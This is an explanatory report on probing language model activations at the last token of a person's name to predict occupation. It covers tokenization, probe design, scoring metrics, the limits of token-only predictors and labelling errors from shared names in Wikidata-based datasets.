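# Probing language models for a person's occupation: what the last token of a name can and cannot show

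## Tokens, activations and probes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Probing is a way to find out what information the network's internal states carry. Researchers record the numbers the network computes while processing a text, then train a small classifier to predict some property of the text from those numbers. Properties of people, such as occupation, are much studied. For *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues collected passages that end in a person's name and took each person's occupation from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts that volunteers edit. They then trained classifiers to tell journalists, athletes or singers from everyone else, and found single units inside the models that respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport. Whether such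 results show that a model has stored these people's occupations depends on what information is available to the classifier.

### From a sentence to activations

A tokenizer cuts a sentence such as "On Tuesday she wrote to Michael Jordan" into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that the model handles as single symbols. Most recent models use a method called byte-pair encoding, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). As *SuperBPE* (2025) describes, the method starts from single bytes, counts all pairs of neighbours in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A preliminary step splits the text into chunks, roughly words, and no merge can cross a chunk boundary. A common word such as "Jordan" therefore becomes one token and a rare surname several, while "Michael Jordan"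 remains at least two tokens however often the pair occurs.

A preceding space can change how a word is split into tokens. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space and two ("Har" and "vard") without one. They worked with Pythia, a family of openly available models from the research group EleutherAI. Barenholtz (2026) found in *World Properties without World Models* that Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names in a large collection of places and historical figures into more than one token, with a median of three. In the example, we assume one token per word, seven in total, so "Jordan" is the final name token.

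The model next replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a table with one row per vocabulary item. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, this vector has 4,096 entries. At this stage "Jordan" has the same vector as it would in a sentence about the river, because the embedding depends only on token identity, meaning which vocabulary item the token is.

The model adds everything it computes afterwards to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At each position, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Layers take their input from the stream, which does no processing itself, and add their output back to it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, there are two types of these layers.

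Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, a head assigns a weight $A_{ij}$ to every position $j$ from the start of the text up to $i$, with the weights summing to one, and adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as the layer receives it, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that belong to the head. Because $j \le i$, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the activations at "Michael" are the same whether the next word is "Jordan" or "Phelps". Researchers probe at "Jordan" because it is the first position that the whole name can affect. Words before the name can also affect the activations there, but words after it cannot.

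MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee and colleagues write the update at one position as

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\mathrm{GELU}\big(W_{\text{fc}}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{fc}}\big) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $\gamma$ is a normalising step, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights, and GELU is a function that pushes strongly negative inputs to nearly zero and lets large positive ones through almost unchanged. The entries of the vector just after GELU are the neurons. Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers with 16,384 neurons each, over half a million in all.

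Some writers use "neuron" for any entry of any internal vector. Gurnee and colleagues use it only for the entries that pass through GELU, for a mathematical reason. Rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's output, so a single coordinate of the stream need not mean anything. GELU acts on each neuron separately, which breaks this symmetry and makes an individual neuron more likely to correspond to something a person would recognise.

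Here, an activation is the vector of numbers at one token position in one layer, from either the residual stream or the neurons. After a few layers, the activation at "Jordan" can differ considerably from the initial embedding. Attention heads may have added information from "Michael" and "wrote", and MLP layers may have responded to the combination. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) uses trained probes to identify nearby tokens from an activation in Meta's Llama-2-7b. At the last token of a multi-token subject, but not at other kinds of token, the probes could no longer reliably identify the preceding tokens or even the token at that position. So an activation at "Jordan" may hold less information about the spelling than the token itself does, and more about the person.

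Some newer transformers, such as DeepSeek's V4 models (DeepSeek, 2026), widen the residual stream into several parallel streams and mix them at each layer. V4's MLP layers also consist of many smaller networks, only some of which run for a given token. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. Anyone who probes a multi-stream model has to decide which streams to use. The studies of people's names mostly concern single-stream models, so the single-stream account is enough to follow them.

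### What a probe is

Fix a layer and a position, here the final name token. Each example $i$ supplies an activation $h_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the person is a journalist and 0 otherwise. The standard probe is a logistic classifier,

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

with one weight in $w$ for each entry of the activation and a single offset $b$. The output $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and one can treat it as the probe's estimate of the probability that the label is 1. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to make

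$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

small, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself stays as it was; only the probe learns.

A probe has to be tested on examples that were not used to train it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate a thousand examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training set is no evidence that the activations encode the label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on up to 1,024 examples per task, chose settings such as the size of the penalty by cross-validation within the training data, and only then scored each probe on a separate test set, which averaged 1,945 examples. In one of their 113 tasks, which is close to the subject of this report, the input is only an athlete's name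 and the label is whether the athlete plays basketball (1 for Jimmy Butler, 0 for Steve Balboni).

The classifier is kept simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues give the extreme example of a "probe" as large as GPT-3, trained only on token embeddings, which could recover practically any property of a text, whether or not the model under study had computed it. A linear probe can compute much less by itself, but it can still combine features. If a model encodes "red" along one direction and "triangle" along another, a linear probe on the sum of the two may seem to show a "red triangle" feature that the model does not have.

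Probes can also combine activations from several tokens. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes one kind that learns how much weight to give each token. For names, this would make the result harder to interpret, because a probe on the whole sentence also receives the activation at a word like "reporter". Most of the work on people probes only the name.

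A $k$-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most $k$ nonzero weights, so it uses at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, it picks out a single neuron, which gives a precise location, and having so few weights leaves it little capacity to construct the property itself. Checking every set of $k$ neurons takes too much computation unless $k$ is small, so researchers often start by ranking neurons by the difference in their average activation between the two classes.

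A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to represent an activation using a few active units from a very large set. The hope is that each unit stands for one recognisable concept. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* uses one for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that keeps 32 of its 32,768 units active.

 *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also trains linear probes on such units, as a check that a change to the autoencoder has not damaged them.

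Probes on these units are easier to interpret than probes on raw activations, but they do not seem to be more accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain over ordinary baselines across their 113 tasks, including tasks with few examples or noisy labels. Other studies have been more favourable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that the results need not conflict, because the studies use different activations, classifiers and baselines. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) applies the k-sparse idea to the new units, scoring its dictionaries by how well the best one or the best five units separate two classes.

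### Scoring a probe

Suppose a test set has 600 names, 100 of them journalists. That is about the share of positives in the occupation data of Gurnee and colleagues. The probe predicts "journalist" whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5, with these (invented) results:

| | Probe predicts journalist | Probe predicts other |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Not a journalist | 40 false positives (FP) | 460 true negatives (TN) |

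Accuracy is 540 out of 600, or 90%. This sounds better than it is, since a rule that never predicts "journalist" would score 83%. Precision and recall concentrate on the positive class:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{80}{120} \approx 0.67, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80$$

Two thirds of the people the probe picks out are journalists, and it finds four fifths of the journalists there are. F1 combines the two figures into one that is high only if both are:

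$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73$$

A rule that always predicts "journalist" gets an F1 score of 0.29, and one that never does gets 0 because it finds no journalists. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the positive class is.

Gurnee and colleagues use F1 as their main measure and also look at its two components, precision and recall. High recall with low precision may mean that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, such as all writers when the label is "journalist". High precision with low recall may mean that it responds to something narrower, such as sports journalists.

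All of these figures depend on the threshold. If we lower it from 0.5 until the probe catches 90 journalists but also produces 100 false positives, F1 drops to 0.62, although the probe's scores have not changed. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two journalists score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the journalist scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kantamneni and colleagues report AUC throughout, so their figures are not on the same scale as the F1 scores of Gurnee and colleagues.

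### Properties of tokens and properties of people

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features. Two of them, whether a token starts with a capital letter and whether the person named is a journalist, look alike in a results table.

A short script can produce the capital-letter labels from the token strings without running the model, because a token such as "Jordan" has its capital in every sentence. A probe that succeeds on this task may therefore only have recovered information from the embedding. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point about prefixes and suffixes, which a probe over all neurons detected fairly well but sparse probes did not. They argue that the model has little need for dedicated neurons for these features because the information is already in the embedding.

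The label "journalist" describes a woman with an entry in Wikidata. The letters in the last token of her name don't contain that label, and people with other jobs share her surname. If a probe at that token still predicts the label well for people outside its training set, the activation there must carry information correlated with being a journalist.

A probe's success shows less about a language model than it seems to. Older language software represented each word by a static embedding, a single fixed vector that summarises which other words tend to occur near it. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each historical figure's name and trained a linear probe on the result to predict the year of death. On held-out people, the probe accounted for 42% to 57% of the variation, depending on the set of vectors, even though no language model had processed the name. A good part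 of a fact about a person can therefore be predictable from the words in the name. Probes on Llama-2's activations did considerably better, so static vectors don't fully explain their success.

Barenholtz tested only dates, so how far the point applies to occupations is an empirical question. But the same doubt applies to the journalist probe. Its score might reflect a fact about this particular woman that the model learned in training, what her name suggests about people with similar names, or a mention of a newspaper two lines earlier. Even if the probe predicts occupation well, we can't tell from its score which of these it detected, or whether the model uses the information when it goes on to write about her.

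## Why the last token of a name does not determine an occupation

The names of Michael Jordan, the basketball player, and Barbara Jordan, the politician, both end in the token "Jordan", so the last token alone does not determine an occupation. This limits how accurately a classifier can predict occupation from the token's identity. The activation at that position can hold more information than the token's identity, and any accuracy above the limit must come from such additional information or another source.

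### One token, many activations

How much information an activation adds to the token's identity depends on the layer. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer receive the same input, so the MLP in the first layer (layer 0) receives only the current token's embedding. Its neurons therefore depend only on that token, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, and take the same values for every Jordan in every text. Neurons in later layers can also depend on earlier tokens. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, the same researchers found a neuron in layer 6 that activates on "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only when the code is written in Go.

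*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect for names that can refer to more than one thing, such as "Obama" or "Oxford". The researchers gave the model each sentence twice in a row and recorded the activation at the last token of the second mention, so that words after the name could also contribute. They then checked whether activations for the same person or place formed their own cluster. Llama-2 7B scored 0.38 at layer 0 and 0.87 at layer 8. (The score is the area under a curve of F1 against ambiguity, not the AUC defined earlier.) Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 but had separated by layer 8. The name is identical, so the difference must come from the surrounding text.

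The separation can shrink with depth. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that activations for two meanings of a word move closer together again in late layers, where the model's predictions for them differ most. A probe that fails in one layer may therefore succeed in another.

### The ceiling for a token-only predictor

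Let $T$ be the final name token and $Y$ the occupation. A predictor that sees only the token has to give the same answer $f(t)$ every time token $t$ occurs. Its accuracy is

$$\sum_t P(t)\, P\big(Y = f(t) \mid t\big) \;\le\; \sum_t P(t)\, \max_y P(y \mid t)$$

because the best answer for each token is the occupation most common among the people whose names end in it. The right-hand side is the ceiling. It applies to any classifier, however complex, whose input depends on the token alone, which includes the embedding and Pythia's layer-0 neurons.

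Accuracy counts only the best guess. The conditional entropy

$$H(Y \mid T) = -\sum_t P(t) \sum_y P(y \mid t) \log_2 P(y \mid t)$$

measures how much uncertainty remains, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose that of 100 mentions ending in "Jordan", 60 are of athletes, 20 of actors, 10 of politicians and 10 of researchers (the counts are invented). The best guess is "athlete", and it is right 60% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

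$$0.6\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.6} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2} + 2 \times 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} \approx 1.57 \text{ bits}$$

Four equally common occupations would give 2 bits, so the token has not narrowed down the occupation very much. If we add 50 mentions of another surname, 45 of actors and 5 of athletes, the ceiling over both surnames is $(60 + 45)/150$, or 70%, and the average uncertainty falls to about 1.20 bits. Someone who could not see the token would be right 43% of the time, so the token is informative but does not determine the occupation.

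The usual probe is binary, which changes the numbers. If the label is "athlete", predicting yes for every Jordan gives a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.75, which would look respectable. AUC is more revealing because a token-only predictor gives all Jordans the same score, so its AUC among them is exactly 0.5 if ties count as half. A probe with an AUC reliably above 0.5 on Jordans it was not trained on must be using information beyond the last token.

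If most surnames occur only once in a sample, each appears to determine its label, so the estimated accuracy ceiling is near 100%. A token-only classifier would do far worse on new people because it would never have seen most of their surnames. Experimenters therefore train a token-only baseline and score it on held-out names.

Uncertainty about the occupation also differs from uncertainty about the person. Sakata and colleagues compute entropy over the people or places a mention can refer to, not over their attributes. If each person has one label, this entropy is at least as large as the entropy of the label, because the person determines the label. For example, if a text mentions Bobby and Jack Charlton equally often and no other Charlton, the surname leaves one bit of uncertainty about which brother it refers to, but none about his occupation, since both were footballers.

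### Why adding a score for the first name is not enough

An obvious improvement is to add a score $s$ for the first name to the score $r$ for the surname, and predict "athlete" when the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Any linear probe on the sum or average of two word vectors has this form. The probe that Barenholtz trained on averaged static vectors is also additive, although it predicts a year and needs no threshold.

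Take first names $A$ and $A'$ and surnames $B$ and $B'$. Suppose that $A\,B$ and $A'\,B'$ are athletes, while $A\,B'$ and $A'\,B$ are not. A correct predictor would need

$$\begin{aligned}
s(A) + r(B) &> \theta, & \qquad s(A') + r(B') &> \theta,\\
s(A) + r(B') &\le \theta, & \qquad s(A') + r(B) &\le \theta.
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the inequalities in the top row gives $s(A) + s(A') + r(B) + r(B') > 2\theta$. Adding those in the bottom row shows that the same sum is at most $2\theta$. These results contradict each other, so no choice of scores satisfies all four inequalities.

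Adam Driver and Will Smith are actors, and Adam Smith was an economist. An additive score, the sum of a first-name term and a surname term, can classify all three correctly, but their scores then determine the score for the fourth combination, Will Driver. If the two actors each score 1 above the threshold and the economist scores 1 below it, anyone called Will Driver scores 3 above it, and so counts as an actor by a wider margin than Adam Driver or Will Smith.

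Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes the same argument about a single neuron in a study of how models recall athletes' sports. A neuron that adds up evidence from the two names and fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for at least one of Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan. More generally, every additive function $f$ satisfies

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

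The proof shows that an additive score cannot be correct for everyone. It does not show that the score will do badly on a particular dataset, since few datasets contain all four people needed for the contradiction. But a thousand first names and a thousand surnames form a million possible full names, and an additive score has only two thousand numbers to describe them. For a person not in the training data, the score can reflect only how the first name and the surname are each separately associated with the occupation.

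### Detecting the pair

A single neuron can detect a particular combination. Let $x$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be 1 if the surname is Jordan. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ sets negative inputs to zero, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$$

is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. This is a logical AND. Pythia's neurons use GELU, which gives nearly the same result:

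| Name | $x$ | $y$ | ReLU$(x+y-1)$ | GELU$(x+y-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |

An attention head must first copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A three-token name needs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y + z - 2)$, and longer names follow the same pattern.

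The neuron's input is itself an additive score with a threshold, which may seem to contradict the proof. There is no conflict, because an additive score can pick out one pair. It fails when a single threshold has to serve several pairs at once. With a separate neuron for each athlete, every pair gets its own threshold before the results are added:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a' + b' - 1)$$

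Here $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ indicate whether the names $A$, $B$, $A'$ and $B'$ are present. The total is 1 for $A\,B$ and $A'\,B'$ and 0 for the two swapped names, as required.

Google DeepMind's team uses a measure it calls the non-linear excess to assess how close a neuron comes to an AND. This is the average activation when both names match, minus the average when only the surname matches, minus the average when only the first name matches, plus the average when neither matches. An additive function gives 0, a perfect AND gives 1 and an OR gives −1. The GELU column above gives 0.68.

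Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that behave roughly like this for ordinary two-word phrases. Their design for "social security" has 2,000 passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 where a different word follows "social" and 4,000 where a different word precedes "security". Only a third of the passages ending in "security" are positive, so a predictor that uses only the last token can reach an F1 score of at most 0.5. Many individual neurons still distinguished their phrase from these alternatives almost perfectly. In a wider range of text, the same neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases, and separating "social security" cleanly from everything else required summing three of them.

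Sharing neurons in this way may be unavoidable for names. GPT-3 has about five million neurons and, according to Gurnee and colleagues, probably stores facts about more people than that. They also argue that linear combinations of token embeddings could not hold the attributes of so many people, so some nonlinear step has to recognise the name and add the right information. The AND construction shows that an MLP layer can perform such a step, but it takes experiments to find out how trained models actually combine the tokens of a name.

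### Names that nearly settle the label

The ceiling can be close to 100% for some tokens. If 95 of 100 mentions of a surname are of one famous athlete, guessing "athlete" is right at least 95% of the time, even if none of the other five are of athletes. The token may also be enough for a performer whose distinctive one-word name is a single token, since there is no first name to consider. In these cases a model could store the occupation in the token's embedding, where a probe could find it before any layer has run.

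A surname that only one well-known person has almost identifies that person, but its last token may not, because tokenizers tend to split rare words and the final piece may be very common. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* shows a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk in which "Monk" is split into "Mon" and "k", and many other surnames could end in "k". A predictor given the whole surname can be much more accurate than one given only the last token, so it matters whether a study uses "the surname" to mean the whole surname or only its last token.

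How a name splits into tokens also depends on the model. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama-3 has one of 128,000, so a surname that is one token in Llama-3 may be several in Llama-2. The token-only ceiling can therefore differ between two models given the same list of names.

### Features that a token does fix

The token determines capitalisation, and any prefix or suffix that lies entirely within it, so for these properties $H(Y \mid T) = 0$ and the ceiling is exactly 100%. It only partly determines language. "Die" is an English verb and a German article, so the token narrows the possibilities, but identifying the language requires context.

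Models also have internal units that track token identity. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million sparse autoencoder units in six models for ones that respond to a single word. They looked at the 20 tokens that activate each unit most strongly. At least 12 of the 20 had to be variants of one word, and the second-highest activation had to be at least 30% lower than the highest. They also excluded fragments of words. In GPT-2 small, 364 units met these conditions, and 331 of them were in layer 0, the first layer, where they made up 1.35% of all units. Gemma-2-2B showed no such concentration in its first layer.

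Cho and colleagues removed such units one at a time to test whether the model depends on them. Wherever a unit was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and recorded the change in its token's logit, the score from which the model computes the token's probability of coming next. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed comparable units of other kinds. The drop was small for proper nouns (0.07 on average, against 0.52 for numbers). The consequences of the drop also depended on how the autoencoder had been trained. With the LlamaScope autoencoders, the token's rank among the model's candidates barely fell for 96–98% of the units, which suggests that other units carried the same information.

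Some of the units correspond to names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". A unit for "Scott" should respond to Ridley Scott and Walter Scott alike, so it gives a probe little information beyond the fact that the name ends in "Scott". GPT-2 small has a layer-0 unit for "Parks" whose strongest activations include "parks", "parking" and "Recreation", and nothing about it suggests Rosa Parks. A sparse probe for occupation that selects units like these will stay close to the token-only ceiling, even though it reads the model's activations rather than the token.

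### Where the missing information can come from

When a probe exceeds the ceiling, the additional information can come from the rest of the name, the surrounding text or the model's weights. With $F$ for the earlier tokens of the name and $C$ for the text before it, the uncertainty facing an ideal predictor can only fall as it sees more:

$$H(Y \mid T) \;\ge\; H(Y \mid F, T) \;\ge\; H(Y \mid C, F, T)$$

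The rest of the name helps predict the occupation even if the person never appeared in the model's training data. "Barbara" in front of "Jordan" makes it very likely that the person is a woman, and the proportion of women differs between occupations. Gurnee and colleagues probe only the surname tokens to weaken correlations between first names and attributes such as gender. This keeps the first name's activations out of the probe's input, but attention may already have copied information from the first name to the surname.

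Surrounding text can reveal a person's occupation. In "the Bulls guard Michael Jordan", the words before the name indicate that he is a basketball player, and a model that had learned nothing about him could still carry this information to the final name token.

The model's weights are the same for every input, so they cannot distinguish two people by themselves, but they can link a particular name to an occupation. In "On Tuesday she wrote to Michael Jordan", neither the words before the name nor the separate tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" mean "basketball". If a probe trained without Jordan's label identifies him as an athlete, and does the same for many other people whose names suggest nothing about their occupation, the link was probably in the model's weights. In the AND construction, the neuron's input weights would detect the pair of tokens and its output weights would add "athlete"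 to the residual stream.

However much a model knows about two people who share a full name, a probe cannot tell them apart when the sentence is also the same. For example, Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a leading machine-learning researcher. The same sentence produces exactly the same activations whichever of them it refers to, so the probe must give both the same occupation.

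## How names are labelled from Wikidata, and what goes wrong when names are shared

The two Michael Jordans are also a problem for whoever labels the data. Gurnee and colleagues needed thousands of passages that end in a person's name, each labelled with that person's occupation. A program matched names in the text against names in Wikidata, without anyone reading the passages to find out who was meant. This takes little work, but it assigns the label by the spelling of the name, regardless of which person the writer meant.

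### From a database entry to a labelled passage

Wikidata publishes its contents as a single large file. Gurnee and colleagues used it to list every person with a recorded value for the property of interest, for example "Barbara Jordan, politician". Where several entries had the same name, they kept the one with the most properties filled in, which prevents one name from having two conflicting labels. Volunteers tend to record more about well-known people, so the count is a rough guide to which person a name in a text is likely to refer to. It is an imperfect measure of fame because Wikidata also treats identifiers in outside databases as properties, so an athlete listed on many sports sites may have more properties than a better-known journalist.

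The researchers then searched for these names in the test portion of the Pile, a large text collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. Test passages resemble the training text, but the model should not have seen them before, so it can't simply have memorised them. The researchers dropped every name that they found only once, without explaining why. A plausible reason is that a name that appears only once is more likely to be an accidental match or to belong to someone obscure, about whom the model has learned little.

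They then cut each passage to 128 tokens so that the name came last, and padded shorter ones with placeholder tokens. Words after the name cannot affect the activations there, so cutting them removes nothing that a probe could have used. In the occupation set, 677,512 of the 768,000 positions hold real tokens, or about 113 per passage. Most of these come before the name, which leaves plenty of room for a mention of the person's job.

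No name occurs more than three times in a set. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find neurons for general knowledge, and without this limit a few very famous people could have dominated the results. If a third of the politician passages named one president, a neuron that responded only to him would look like a fairly good politician neuron. The occupation set has 6,000 passages, so it must contain at least 2,000 different names.

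The limit does not stop the same name from appearing in both the training and the test set. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 80% of passages to training, and a name has three passages. If one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%. A probe could then do well on the test set by memorising the people it was trained on. To measure how well it works for new people, the researcher has to put all passages with the same name on the same side of the split.

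Finally, the probe receives only the activations at the surname, which weakens clues from the first name. Most surnames consist of several tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues don't specify how they combined the activations. For features that span several tokens, they describe taking either the mean or the maximum of each neuron's activations as general options. Suppose the tokenizer splits the surname Monk into "Mon" and "k". With the mean, half of the probe's input comes from "Mon", before the model has processed the whole name. With the maximum, a neuron that responds only to "Mon" counts as much as one that responds to the complete name. Either way, the result describes the whole surname, not strictly its last token.

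### Five sets and their baselines

Gurnee and colleagues built four more sets in the same way. The last column below gives the F1 score for always answering "yes", calculated from the positive share.

| Property | Passages | Classes | Positive share | Real tokens per passage | F1 of always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 6,000 | 6 | 0.17 | 113 | 0.29 |
| Sport | 5,000 | 5 | 0.20 | 115 | 0.33 |
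| Sex or gender | 6,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 115 | 0.67 |
| Alive or dead | 6,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 115 | 0.67 |
| US political party | 3,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 113 | 0.67 |

The six occupations are actor, athlete, journalist, politician, researcher and singer. The sports are American football, association football, baseball, basketball and ice hockey, and the parties are the Democrats and the Republicans. Each class becomes a separate yes-or-no task.

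If a share $\pi$ of the passages is positive, always answering "yes" gives a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

An F1 score of 0.6 is therefore about twice the baseline for "journalist", but for "female" it is worse than answering "yes" every time.

In every set, the share of positive examples is one divided by the number of classes, which suggests that the researchers drew equal numbers from each class, around 1,000 passages per occupation. Real text is not so evenly divided. If singers are rarer in real text than in the dataset, a probe with the same recall and false positive rate will have lower precision on real text.

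Gurnee and colleagues also trained their probes with balanced class weights, so that the two classes contribute equally to the training loss. With one journalist for every five others, each journalist counts five times as much as each of the others. This lowers the probability needed for a "yes" from one half to about one sixth. A useful probe can then have a lower accuracy than the 83% of a rule that always answers "no". If it finds 80% of the journalists and wrongly picks out 20% of the others, its accuracy is 80% and its F1 score is 0.57.

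What a probe learns also depends on the negative class. For "journalist", the negatives are actors, athletes, politicians, researchers and singers. The set has no class for nurses or lawyers, so a good score does not show that the probe could tell journalists from either. Gurnee and colleagues discuss the same problem for "politician". If the dataset contains only people's names, a probe cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for anything political, including the words "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens instead, the probe may only have found a feature for people. They ran into the first problem with sports. The neurons they found using athletes' names also responded to other words connected with the same sport, except for the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canadian things in general.

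### Where the labels go wrong

The rule for shared names assigns each name to one person throughout the dataset, regardless of context. This is risky because the Pile combines Wikipedia with sources as varied as court opinions, patents, scientific papers and emails from the energy company Enron. If a paper thanks Michael Jordan for helpful comments, the name very probably refers to the machine-learning researcher, but it will be labelled "athlete" if the basketball player's Wikidata entry is fuller. An Enron employee who shares a singer's name will be labelled a singer. Counting duplicate names in Wikidata would not show how often such errors occur, because most people who appear in emails and court records have no entry.

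Variant forms of a name cause errors that the rule cannot catch. Suppose Wikidata lists the Louisiana senator as "John Kennedy" and the president as "John F. Kennedy". The names differ, so the rule finds no conflict to resolve. Every passage that calls the president "John Kennedy" then gets the senator's label, which is Republican in the party set.

The order of the steps can cause more labelling errors for properties that few people have. Gurnee and colleagues first list only people with a value for the chosen property, and then deal with shared names. A film star with no recorded party is therefore missing from the party list. If a little-known state legislator has the same name, the list has no better-known entry for that name, and passages about the film star are labelled with the legislator's party.

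String matching also picks up things that are not people, and parts of longer names. "John Hancock" is a politician who signed the Declaration of Independence, but also an insurance company. "George Washington" matches the beginning of "George Washington Bridge" and of "George Washington Carver", who was an agricultural scientist. Because the passage ends with the matched name, it omits the "Bridge" or "Carver" that would show what the name refers to. Keeping that word would not help, because the model processes "Washington" first.

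Labels can still be wrong when the program has found the right person. Wikidata lists several occupations for many people, such as Ronald Reagan, who was an actor and later a politician. But the published shares of positive labels suggest that almost every passage has just one of the six occupations. If each passage has at least one, the six shares add up to one plus the fraction of passages with a second. The average share is 0.17, rounded to two decimals, so that fraction is at most 5%. People with two of the six occupations are therefore either rare in the set or missing one of those labels. If Reagan is labelled only as an actor, a probe that correctly classifies him as a politician is counted as wrong.

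Some properties change with time. Senator Kennedy was a Democrat until 2007, so a recent copy of Wikidata would wrongly label him a Republican in a passage from 2004. Someone who died after a passage was written but before the database was copied would be labelled dead in a text that describes him as alive. These errors probably affect party and being alive more than occupation, though occupations change too, as when a retired footballer enters parliament.

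### What wrong labels do to the score

Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels in a yes-or-no task. A perfect probe, one that always gives the true answer for the person in the passage, disagrees with exactly these labels. Its measured accuracy is therefore $1 - e$. For a probe whose true accuracy is $a$, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

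The first term covers the cases where both the probe and the label are right. The second covers the cases where both are wrong, which in a yes-or-no task means that they agree. With $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the measured accuracy is 82%. If $e$ is known and below one half, the true accuracy is $a = (m - e)/(1 - 2e)$.

F1 is more sensitive than accuracy when the positive class is small. Suppose that 10% of the passages are about a namesake, whose real occupation is equally likely to be any of the six. For most of these passages the answer to "is this a journalist?" is still "no", so only 2.8% of the yes/no labels are wrong, and a perfect probe reaches an accuracy of 97%. But one in twelve of the passages labelled "journalist" is about a namesake who is not a journalist, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.92.

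The formula for $m$ assumes that the probe's mistakes are independent of the label errors, which is doubtful for names. The labels are wrong when they describe the best-known person with a name but the passage is about someone else, and a language model may well have learned most about the best-known person too. A probe that always predicts that person's occupation could agree with every namesake label, including the wrong ones, while a probe that correctly predicts the other person's occupation would be marked wrong. Label errors can therefore lower a better probe's score without affecting a worse one's. If a manual check finds that 10% of the labels are wrong, and a probe still agrees with 97% of all the labels, it must agree with at least 70% of the wrong ones.

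Namesake errors can lead a probe to learn a different pattern, because the same string gets the same label every time, in both training and testing. Random label errors just make the original pattern harder to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under random errors by flipping up to half of the training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged.

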